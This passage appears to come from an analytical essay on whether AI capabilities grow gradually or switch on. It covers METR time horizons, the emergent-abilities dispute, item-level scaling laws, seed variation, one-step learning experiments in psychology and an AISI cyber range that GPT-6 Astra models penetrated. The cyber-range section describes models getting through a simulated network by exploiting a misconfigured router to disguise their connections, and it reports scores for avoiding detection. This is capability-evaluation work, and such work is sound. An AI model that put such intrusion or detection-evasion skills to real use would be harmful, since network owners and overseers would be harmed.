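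METR (2026) sets out the curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length. For a task of length *t* and a model with a 50% time horizon of *h*, it can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta}$$

The 50% and 80% horizons determine the slope, β = ln 4 / ln(*h*₅₀/*h*₈₀). For Opus 4.6, these horizons are about 12 hours and 70 minutes, so its slope is about 0.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Opus 4.5 under the older version of the method, which give about the same slope.

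A slope of 0.6 is very gentle. Doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by only about a third, and the success rate falls from 90% to 10% only when tasks become more than a thousand times as long.

The slope is gentle partly because models sometimes fail easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures on them flatten the fit. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.9. Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, and METR estimates that one person's completion time has only an 80% chance of being within about a factor of three of the true length.

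Most of the remaining slope probably comes from differences between tasks, since two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six attempts at a task would all give the same result only about 3% of the time. Its results are much closer to the language example, in which a 50% success rate meant always passing half of the lists and never the other half.

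The differences between models look more gradual. METR found that its curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks best when all models shared one slope. With a shared slope, newer models have the same curve shifted towards longer tasks, as would be expected if a graded capability had grown. However, the estimates for the newest models are imprecise. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

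### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed another curve for METR's data in 2025. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of success then halves with every additional *h* minutes:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

On this account, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be almost 4 hours instead of 70 minutes.

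METR also tried a Weibull curve, which is standard in survival studies and can be written as 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). Ord's curve is the special case *k* = 1. METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 under this curve imply that *k* is about 0.5, so the chance of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer.

| Task length | Logistic, β = 0.6 | Constant chance of failure | Weibull, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 80% | 93% | 80% |
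| Half the horizon | 60% | 71% | 61% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 30% | 6% | 25% |
| Ten times the horizon | 20% | 0.1% | 11% |

The logistic and Weibull curves are almost the same up to the horizon and differ mainly on much longer tasks. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it can hardly compare the two curves for Opus 4.6.

These figures are evidence against a single constant failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every extra hour of task length on half of the tasks, and with every extra 24 hours on the other half. Its average success is 74% on one-hour tasks, 48% on four-hour tasks and 32% on 16-hour tasks. A single rate that halved success every four hours would give 84%, 50% and 6%. The mixed curve flattens out because nearly all the successes on long tasks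 come from the half with the low failure rate.

On Ord's account, an agent can have every capability that a long task requires and still usually fail. For example, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Its success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer because mistakes accumulate, not because it only partly has a capability. METR's logistic curve doesn't identify the cause of failure, so it is compatible with accumulated mistakes, with graded capabilities, and with all-or-none capabilities that the agent has for some tasks and lacks for others.

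GPT-5's results fit a single failure rate poorly. Under a single rate, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would pass 63% of its attempts at a 90-minute task and 40% at a three-hour task, with mixed results on nearly all tasks in between. If slips explain its failures, the rate of slips must be close to zero on some tasks and very high on others of the same length.

Accumulated slips explain counting even less well. If a model had the same chance of losing count at every letter, its success rate would fall from 80% to 20% over a distance twice the length at which it succeeds half the time. Dai and Fan's median distance was about a tenth of the limit, and even GPT-5.6 Sol's unusually gradual fall took less than half of the limit. Most of these models count reliably almost up to the limit and then fail much more suddenly than independent slips would cause them to.

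## Scores that jump as models grow

The counting and time-horizon experiments varied the task. Researchers can also keep the test the same and compare small models with large ones. In 2022, Wei and colleagues claimed that some abilities, which they called emergent, are absent in small language models and appear suddenly in large ones. Models score close to chance up to some size and far above it beyond that size, so nobody could have predicted the improvement from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues listed 137 examples.

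*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys the dispute that followed. It describes a jump in accuracy on three-digit addition that Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps. Both papers are now dated, since they studied GPT-3 and other models of its generation, and current models add three-digit numbers easily. But it is still unclear what a sudden rise in a score means, and newer studies have found evidence on both sides.

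### Twenty correct tokens

Suppose that an answer has *K* tokens and that the grader passes it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{pass})=p^K$$

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives the following pass rates.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of correct tokens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
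| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |

The 18-percentage-point rise in accuracy per token raises the pass rate by 66 points. At 50% accuracy per token, the pass rate is only about one in a million, so a model could have improved earlier from 50% to 80% and still failed nearly every item on an ordinary test.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens of an answer would have to change to make it correct. The scores then improved smoothly with model size. Using more test items, they also found that small models passed more often than chance. They produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by the way they designed the experiments.

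The argument also predicts how steep a jump can be. Let ℓ = −ln *p* be the model's loss per token, which is lower when it gives the right token a higher probability. The pass rate is then *e*^(−*K*ℓ). If the loss falls as a power of model size *N*, so that ℓ = *cN*^(−α), then

$$P(\text{pass})=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\alpha}\right],\qquad N_0=(cK)^{1/\alpha}$$

The length of the answer affects only *N*₀, the size at which the pass rate reaches 37%. Longer answers therefore move the rise to larger models, but on a logarithmic scale of size they don't make it any steeper. For any length of answer, the loss per token has to fall about 22-fold to raise the pass rate from 10% to 90%. Halving the loss would raise it only from 10% to 32%. If researchers saw a pass rate climb from 10% to 90% while the loss on the answer tokens merely halved, they would need another explanation.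 (This assumes that the tokens are equally hard and that errors on them are independent.)

### How much of the addition jump remains

The same calculation explains part of the jump in three-digit addition. If each answer had three digits and the model had to get all three right, with errors independent across digits, the three pass rates would imply accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The pass rate rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by 19 points per doubling between the last two. The implied accuracy per digit rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so only the pass rate accelerated.

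But the improvement from 22% to 93% is large, and the scoring rule doesn't explain it. There was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a 13-fold gap, so the three results can't show whether accuracy rose steadily across that range or all at once.

Berti and colleagues raise several objections to the rescoring. One is that edit distance can give nearly full marks to a badly wrong answer. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but may need to change only one token. They also point out that some of Schaeffer's smoother-looking plots had a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space.

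Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found none under most scoring rules. They counted a jump only if the gap between the highest and lowest scores was more than 100 times the median change from one model to the next. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, that ratio is only 8.5. The ratio depends mostly on how flat the curve is before the rise, so it misses a sharp rise that follows slow progress.

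All-or-nothing scoring can create a jump, but it doesn't explain every jump researchers have found. Wei and colleagues had already tried giving partial credit, and scores still rose sharply on modular arithmetic, the periodic table, French-English translation and transliteration into phonetic symbols.

### Scores that wait for the loss to fall

Du and colleagues (2024) argued for plotting scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared the training loss of checkpoints saved during training with their scores on twelve tasks. On several tasks, including MMLU, the school word problems of GSM8K and the Chinese exam questions of C-Eval, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then improved abruptly. Models of different sizes performed similarly when their losses were equal, so a small model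 could match a large one if it was trained for longer.

The 20-token argument doesn't apply to MMLU or C-Eval, where an answer is a single letter. But multiple-choice scoring can still create a jump, because a model passes an item only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose the right option rises from 24% to 26% while the most probable wrong option falls from 26% to 24%, and the other two stay at 25%. The item changes from a fail to a pass, although the probabilities have hardly changed.

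Du and colleagues checked for this with two continuous measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the rest), so 0 is perfect. In the example, it improves only from 0.77 to 0.73. The jumps on MMLU and C-Eval remained under both measures, so choosing the most probable option can't have caused them.

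This is good evidence that scores on some tests start to rise only when models reach a particular loss. It is weaker evidence for an all-or-none capability, because scores can climb gradually after that point. For example, a model might have to learn to connect the letters A to D with the options before its knowledge can affect its score. That skill could be close to all-or-none even if the knowledge is graded.

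The loss threshold isn't universal either. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady and colleagues, who found that two models predicted text equally well but performed very differently on tasks after a shift in the data. Berti and colleagues also note that the models Du and colleagues trained covered a fairly narrow range.

Gu and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition in the loss itself. They mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how well models of different sizes learned the facts. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Learning started suddenly once the share, or the size of the model, passed a critical value. They explain this by treating the model as allocating a limited capacity optimally. On that account, a small model does better by using its capacity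 on the web text until the biographies are common enough to be worth learning. This is probably the strongest evidence in the survey against the view that scoring creates all the jumps, since the experimenters controlled the data and didn't use a pass mark. But it concerns memorising facts, and reasoning may not work the same way.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think both sides rely on the wrong evidence, because no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show that an ability is emergent. Researchers would instead have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. This definition of emergence is stricter than the one Wei and colleagues used, but meeting it still wouldn't show whether the ability is all-or-none, because a mechanism can also work to varying degrees.

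### One model per size, or thousands

A typical curve in the early papers had one model at each size. Such a curve can't separate the effect of size from the effects of training data, length of training or luck. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that two training runs of the same size can end with very different scores. So if a 10-billion-parameter model fails a test and a 100-billion-parameter model passes it, a second model of each size might have reversed the result. The curve also can't show what happens between the sizes tested.

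Sun and Wang (2025) used far more models. Berti and colleagues report that the study covered two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models on six benchmarks and the other with 4,569 models on six harder ones. Sun and Wang fitted a flexible curve relating score to model size on each benchmark, allowing for differences between architectures. All twelve curves changed gradually, with no sharp transition. Beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones, gains became unpredictable, and scores fell on three of the harder benchmarks.

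These results make it unlikely that abilities switch on at the same size in all models. They don't rule out jumps within each family of models, because families that jump at different sizes can average into a smooth curve, as the ten languages did in the sorting example. This kind of curve-fitting also tends to smooth out a sudden jump.

Du's findings suggest another reason for the smoothness. If scores start to rise at a certain loss, some models of a given size will have reached it and others won't, because some have trained on much more text. A plot of scores against model size would then blur even a sharp threshold. Du's analysis is therefore compatible with Sun and Wang's, although the survey places them on opposite sides of the dispute.

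### A separate curve for every question

All these studies averaged over the items in a benchmark. In Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, the unit is the single question. (Schaeffer is one of the four researchers.) They found that ability grows in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *C*, the number of calculations used to train the model. In symbols,

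$$\theta=u\ln C+v$$

Each question then has its own difficulty and slope *a*ⱼ, and the probability of answering it correctly follows the two-parameter logistic curve. A benchmark's score is the average of these probabilities. Even if ability grows steadily, that average may or may not jump, depending on how widely the difficulties are spread. In an invented example, two benchmarks have only questions with a slope of 3. On one, all the questions have a difficulty of 3, and on the other, they are spread equally over difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

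| Ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulties | 0.2% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Spread difficulties | 21% | 36% | 50% | 64% | 79% |

The first benchmark seems to show an emergent ability and the second steady progress, even though the same models were tested on both and success on individual questions rises equally steeply in each. A jump in a benchmark's average may therefore mean only that its questions are similar in difficulty. The 20-token argument attributes a jump to how each answer is graded, but this explanation works even when every answer is a single letter.

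Using compute also helps with the problem that the ability scale can be stretched, because compute has its own unit. To raise the probability of success on a question from 10% to 90%, compute has to grow by a factor of 81^(1/(*a*ⱼ*u*)). This factor is 81 when *a*ⱼ*u* is 1 and about 1.6 when *a*ⱼ*u* is 10. A researcher could list the questions with the smallest factors and look for what they have in common.

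Truong and colleagues fitted the model to 6,612 checkpoints of language models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 37,682 multiple-choice questions. They used the probability that each model gave to the correct option instead of pass-fail results. In a simulation with very little noise in those probabilities, two models were enough to estimate the difficulty of the questions almost perfectly, while pass-fail results required at least 64 models.

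They also estimated each checkpoint's ability from a benchmark's easier questions and used it to predict the average probability of the right answer on the harder ones. The predictions were close, and ability on the ARC Easy science questions also predicted results on the harder ARC Challenge set. If success on the hard questions depended on a separate capability that appeared or disappeared independently of the others, ability on the easier questions should not have predicted it.

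However, Truong and colleagues had already estimated the difficulty and slope of the hard questions from other models' answers. If success on each of those questions always jumped at a fixed level of ability, the fitted slopes would be steep and the predictions would still be good. The result therefore shows that a single measure of ability predicts performance on both sets fairly well, but not that success on each question rises gradually. Truong and colleagues assumed the S-shaped curves and did not compare them with steps.

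The method also worked badly where a jump would be most likely. On three benchmarks, including the yes-no questions of BoolQ, it produced no trend that could predict the results of larger models. The researchers attribute this to questions that are nearly identical in difficulty and slope. In the invented example, scores on such a benchmark stay flat until ability nears the shared difficulty, then rise quickly. In a smaller experiment with repeated attempts, the researchers left out questions that models almost never passed, so its data can't show how success on the hardest questions begins.

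### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into

Scores on Zero Energy, the simulated company network from the opening section, jumped as abruptly as any in the older papers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run. All three models came out between July and November 2026. To pass, a model had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password in the research part of the network. A model that reached every other computer but didn't recover it would still have failed.

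The counts of full solves don't show whether Sol got stuck at the start or just short of the password, and Help Net Security's detailed account of the test gives no figure for partial progress. For the earlier range, The Last Ones, AISI also plots the average number of steps completed out of 32 against the amount of text the model has processed, which is how we know that Claude Opus 4.6 typically got halfway but never finished. Zero Energy is harder to score this way because it has no planned route and so no fixed list of steps, but its three parts (corporate, management and research) could serve as rough milestones.

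The run times show a gradual gain that the pass-fail scores don't show, but only between the two Astra models, which both had perfect scores. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least half of its runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed at least half. Sol would still have scored zero, and the three results would have looked much more like steady progress.

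According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI also says that Sol could succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup. Removing a token limit made such a difference in AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 dependably solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, the same model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

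Tests of shorter tasks give some indirect evidence of how far apart Sol and GPT-6 Astra are. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual tasks both in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, while Sol averaged 94% and 85%. On avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51%.

Small differences like these can grow large over a long attack, for the same reason that a small gain per token can greatly raise a pass rate. If Zero Energy required 20 successes in a row at tasks that Sol passes 85% of the time, Sol would succeed about 4% of the time and would fail ten attempts in a row 67% of the time. A model that never failed such tasks would always succeed. This calculation is only a rough sketch, since an agent can retry a failed step, and the steps in Zero Energy may have been much harder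 than Irregular's tasks.

AISI's observations of the Astra models, however, could be a sign of a new capability. To get through the network, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. But the earlier ranges AISI described had planted weaknesses, so a model could finish them without doing original research, and the absence of this behaviour there doesn't show that older models were incapable of it. The misconfigured router could also explain the jump in scores, because it let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected systems directly. If every successful run depended on that shortcut, the difference between never succeeding and always succeeding might be whether a model found it.

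The small gaps on individual tasks make a gradual gain between Sol and GPT-6 Astra plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. AISI could test this by giving Sol larger budgets or by starting it further into the network. Mathur reports that AISI plans something close to the second test for the next version of Zero Energy, in which models will start from one position outside the network and another inside it. A model that succeeds only from the inside would get a zero under the present pass mark, even though it could do the rest of the attack.

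## Repeated training runs and learning histories

Most studies in the last section compared finished models, usually one at each size. Researchers can also follow one learner over time, or train the same model repeatedly and compare the results. Around 1960, psychologists disagreed about whether a person learns a simple fact in one step or gradually, and they developed a test that needs only a record of passes and failures.

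### Learning in one step

In *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, Bower (1961) had 29 students learn which of two responses, 1 or 2, went with each of ten pairs of consonants. On every trial they went through the whole list, guessing if they had to, and saw the right answer after each response.

In Bower's model, a student who hasn't learned an item guesses, and is right with probability 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of possible responses. After each trial the student has a fixed chance *c* of learning the item, and from then on always gets it right. The chance of an error on trial *n* is therefore

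$$q_n=\left(1-\frac1N\right)(1-c)^{n-1}$$

The expected number of errors per item is (1 − 1/*N*)/*c*. The students averaged 1.45 errors, which gives a *c* of 0.344.

The main alternative was the linear model, in which learning is gradual and the chance of an error on each item shrinks by the fraction *c* after every trial. It gives the same formula for *q*ₙ as the one-step model, so the average learning curve can't distinguish them. In the one-step model, the average rises smoothly only because students learn different items on different trials, just as averaging ten sharp limits produced a slope in the sorting example.

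The models make different predictions about the trials before a student's last error on an item. In the one-step model, an error shows that the student hadn't learned the item yet, so every earlier response to it must also have been a guess. The proportion correct before the last error should therefore stay at the guess rate. In the linear model, the chance of success rises on every trial, whether or not an error comes later. The table uses Bower's value of *c*.

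| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all items, both models | 50% | 67% | 78% | 86% | 91% | 94% |
| Correct before the last error, one-step model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct before the last error, linear model | 50% | 67% | 78% | 86% | 91% | 94% |

Bower added data from 47 more people, for a total of 760 learning sequences, to test a closely related prediction. In the one-step model, a person who makes an error on any trial is no closer to learning the item than at the start, so the average number of errors still to come should be the same whenever the error occurs. After an error on the first trial, people made about two more errors on that item on average, and this average stayed nearly constant for errors on each of the first six trials. Under the linear model, it should have fallen to about 0.5 by trial six.

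The one-step model also came closer to the original data on 17 of the 19 statistics for which Bower had predictions from both models. In an overall test of how well each model predicted a response from the previous three, the chi-square was 9.4 for the one-step model and 98.4 for the linear model. A value above about 14 counts against a model at the 5% level.

### Looking for a rise before the last error

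Suppes and Ginsberg (1963), in *A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models*, turned the flatness prediction into a general test and applied it to seven experiments, including Bower's. The others involved children learning concepts, students choosing between two keys, and rats in a maze. To run the test, an analyst removes each learner's last error and everything after it, divides the remaining trials into blocks, and calculates

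$$\chi^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n_t(\hat p_t-\hat p)^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

Here *n*ₜ is the number of responses in block *t*, *p̂*ₜ is the proportion correct in that block, and *p̂* is the proportion correct overall. If the true proportion is constant, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with *T* − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppes and Ginsberg ran the test 16 times on these experiments and their subgroups, and none was significant. In Bower's data, the proportion correct before the last error stayed near 50% while overall accuracy rose to 96% by the seventh trial.

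Learners can do better than chance even while their accuracy stays flat. In one experiment, 48 first-grade children judged whether two small sets were the same. Before their last error they were right 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. These children could evidently do part of the task already, and their flat accuracy shows only that they weren't visibly getting better at the rest.

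Suppes and Ginsberg then noticed that their test was biased towards finding a flat proportion correct. They had grouped responses by trial number, but some people learned much sooner than others. If people improve shortly before they master an item, the fast learners' improvement raises the proportion correct in the early blocks, so the overall proportion can look flat even if every individual improves.

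They corrected this by dividing each learner's trials before the last error into quarters. Six of the ten resulting curves rose significantly. In the two-key experiment, the proportion correct was 45% in each of the first two quarters, 54% in the third and 79% in the last. Bower's raw data were not available, so the analysis could not test the best-known example of flatness.

These curves don't fit the linear model either, because it predicts the fastest improvement at the start. Suppes and Ginsberg estimated that the one-step model accounted for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the data. They suggested a compromise in which a person learns two parts of an item, each in one step, and relies on one of the two on each trial. With a guess rate of 50%, the chance of success goes from 50% to 75% to 100%. If the second part is easier to learn once the first is in place, the curve stays low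 and then bends upwards near the end, as most of the rising curves did.

But slips could also produce the late rise. Bower's model has no slips, and Suppes and Ginsberg dealt with them by ignoring any errors after a long run of correct responses, such as ten in a row for the rats. Suppose a rat learns the maze in one step but still takes a wrong turn 5% of the time. It has a 40% chance of making at least one wrong turn in the next ten trials, so its last counted error may be a slip. The analysis would then treat the correct turns just before that slip as responses from before learning, and accuracy in the last quarter would rise even though the rat learned all at once.

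### Replacing the pairs that people missed

Another experiment tested whether people learn anything from a failed attempt. *The one-trial learning controversy and its aftermath* (Roediger and Arnold, 2012) describes how Irvin Rock gave two groups lists of paired items in 1957. One group kept the same list until they got every pair right. For the other group, Rock replaced each pair a person missed with a new one. If people had partly learned the missed pairs, replacing them would have wasted that progress, and the second group should have taken longer. The two groups needed the same number of trials, and Rock concluded that learning was all-or-none.

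Critics objected that replacement selects easy pairs. Suppose half of the available pairs are easy, with a 60% chance of being learned on each trial, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Easy pairs are more likely to be learned and kept, so they will make up 75% of the final list. Each place on the list takes an average of 2.5 trials to fill with a learned pair with replacement, and 3.3 without it. So if learning happens in one step, the replacement group should finish sooner. A tie would suggest that the group without replacement gained something from seeing missed pairs again.

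To check this, Breckenridge and Kooker (1969), in *On Rock's one-trial learning controversy*, added a third group. Each person in this group learned, by ordinary repetition, the pairs that someone in the replacement group had ended up with. These two groups differed significantly in their number of errors, so repetition made a difference when the pairs were the same. The original repetition group didn't differ significantly from either of them, so its result met neither criterion for a clear answer. The replacement group also differed from both repetition groups in how many pairs it recalled one minute after learning, which Breckenridge and Kooker interpreted as support for gradual learning.

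Other evidence favoured Rock. Jensen (1963) plotted individual people's results on single items as they learned a list in order, and found that success jumped in one trial from the guess rate to nearly 100%. Such plots can mislead, because if an analyst lines up the records at the last error, success afterwards is 100% by definition, and even gradual learning will seem to end in a jump. Roediger and Arnold, who are sympathetic to Rock, think the field dismissed his work too quickly and conclude that how people learn associations is still an open question.

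### Hundreds of runs of the same training

For language models, the counterpart of an average learning curve is a plot of average score against model size. This plot can rise smoothly even if each trained model either acquires the skill or doesn't. If only one model is trained at each size, the plot can jump even though the chance of acquiring the skill rises smoothly with size.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured that chance by training small networks to add long numbers. At each network size they used 200 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to get every digit right when adding 40-digit numbers.

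The smallest networks all failed. At many larger sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer numbers and one that did well. As the networks grew, the share of runs scoring above 20% and the average score of those runs both rose mostly gradually. But the most common score jumped when the successful cluster became the larger one.

Training only one network at each size can make a gradual rise in the success rate look like a sudden jump. Suppose that training succeeds 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 54% chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. The researcher would probably report that the skill appears at the first size that succeeded.

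Network size matters as well as chance. In a separate counting task, Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 250 seeds per size. Every one-layer network, however wide, failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on, so there seems to be a minimum capacity below which no seed leads to success. Above that minimum, larger networks sometimes did worse on average. As four-layer networks got wider, their average counting score first fell, because runs became less likely to succeed, and then rose. The average among successful runs improved throughout.

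Zhao and colleagues also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters, the explanation at the centre of the dispute over emergent abilities. The clusters remained when they scored each sum by its highest loss on any digit or other token, a measure that changes continuously as the network improves.

This is good evidence that runs of the same training can end in distinct states. It doesn't show that the skill is all-or-none within the successful cluster, because average accuracy there still depended on network size. Rescaling the scores can merge or separate two humps in their distribution, so a range of scores that no run falls into would be stronger evidence of distinct states.

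### Models that could not give an answer

Training hundreds of full-sized language models would be far too expensive, so for a test on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Zhao and colleagues started from a trained Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then continued training the whole network on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

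| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Scores across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | most near 0% |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | all around 25% or higher |

At 10%, the loss on MMLU also had more than one peak. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. They found *p* < 0.001. The loss on the general training text had only one peak, so the split wasn't a sign that some runs had simply gone worse overall. (It is also a split between separately trained models, unlike the two peaks across items that one model can show on a benchmark.)

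The models in the low cluster scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. A lack of academic knowledge can't explain their scores, because guessing would have earned about 25%. The experiment therefore shows an all-or-none difference in following an answer format, which almost every current chatbot can do.

The models' knowledge of the subjects looks more graded. Within the upper cluster, some runs scored 25%, which they could have reached by guessing in the right format, and others scored higher because they had also recovered some of the original model's knowledge. The accuracy scores don't measure how much knowledge the failing runs had, but an evaluator could test for it by ignoring their written output and comparing the probabilities they gave to the four option letters, or to the full text of the options. If a failing run gave the right option the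 highest probability well over 25% of the time, it had a good deal of knowledge that its score of zero didn't reflect.

All 80 runs began with the same trained weights in most of the network, so they differed less at the start than 80 models trained from scratch would have. The clusters show that relearning how to use an existing network can lead to either of two outcomes, but not that acquiring the knowledge in the first place would.

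#### Two rules for forming a question

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules. One moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the second rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

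Across 80 seeds at each size, three-layer networks clustered around 70% on test sentences where the rules disagree. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger networks were more all-or-none than the smaller ones, which apparently followed neither rule consistently.

A six-layer network that scores 0% consistently applies a different rule from the English one, rather than a weak version of it. By the criteria of De Boeck, Wilson and Acton, this is a difference in kind, as in the decimals example. That makes it the clearest all-or-none result of the three, although it concerns which of two rules a network applies, not whether it has a rule at all.

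### A jump inside one training run

The clusters show only where training runs end. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters through training. Each size has ten sets of checkpoints, one per seed. In one task, the model was given a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number.

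At the smaller sizes, some runs never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs did, and larger models learned sooner on average. But runs of the same size learned at very different times. The probability a model assigned to the right number stayed very small for much of training, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so a pass mark can't have caused the jump. Baherwani and colleagues found similar jumps when models had to repeat a phrase from earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, or work out which of two people in a sentence would receive something.

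They traced the jumps to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. Just before the jump in the number task, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Just after it, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues went back to the last checkpoint before the jump. They gave one head at a time its attention pattern from after the jump, kept the rest of the network unchanged, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Transferring the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the gain. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to use the right information, but its heads were attending to the wrong parts of the input.

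Baherwani and colleagues picked the heads that helped most, so some improvement was expected, but recovering most of it is more impressive. They found further support in a toy task where they knew the correct attention pattern. The network had to calculate each of 16 output bits from three of the input bits. Normally its loss fell in sudden drops, each when it learned the pattern for another output. When they biased its attention towards the correct pattern from the start, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

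The mechanism explains why a gain might be abrupt, but it isn't all-or-none. In the Pythia models, transferring more heads raised the probability further, so an intermediate state is possible even if training passes through it quickly.

The models also didn't learn the whole skill at once. Even within the copying task, the jump came at different times for different prompts, so Baherwani and colleagues mostly followed one prompt per task. In the 410-million-parameter models, about 6 of the 16 most influential heads for one copying prompt were also in the top 16 for another, compared with one or two expected by chance. The prompts therefore seem to rely on some of the same heads. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that a model learns how to copy and when to copy separately. Average success over many prompts could then rise smoothly, like Bower's learning curve, even though success on each prompt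 jumps.

### The flatness test on checkpoints

An evaluator could apply Suppes and Ginsberg's test to a model's checkpoints by giving each checkpoint the same multiple-choice items, finding the last checkpoint that fails each item, and checking whether the pass rate before that checkpoint stays at the guess rate. But a saved checkpoint, unlike a person, doesn't learn from the test, so the evaluator can do better by using repeated attempts to estimate the success probability at every checkpoint.

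For one item, the success probability at training step *t* might follow

$$P(t)=g+\frac{1-s-g}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

where *g* is the guess rate, *s* is the slip rate, and *t*₀ is the midpoint of the rise. The rise from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 4.4/*k* training steps. This version also allows for slips, which can make the original test find a rise before the last error where there is none.

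The evaluator should use some of the attempts to locate the rise and others to measure its shape. If the same attempts were used for both, choosing the boundary that best separates passes from failures would make the rise look sharper than it is. The evaluator should also align items on their own midpoints before averaging, for the same reason that Suppes and Ginsberg divided each learner's trials into quarters, and shuffle the options on each attempt, as in the second-choice test.

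Training can also undo what a model has learned, which Bower's model doesn't allow. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that a model would keep answering correctly after its first correct answer, and report that this held in their tests. On harder items, an evaluator would need to check for later failures before treating any single step as the point when the model learned the item.

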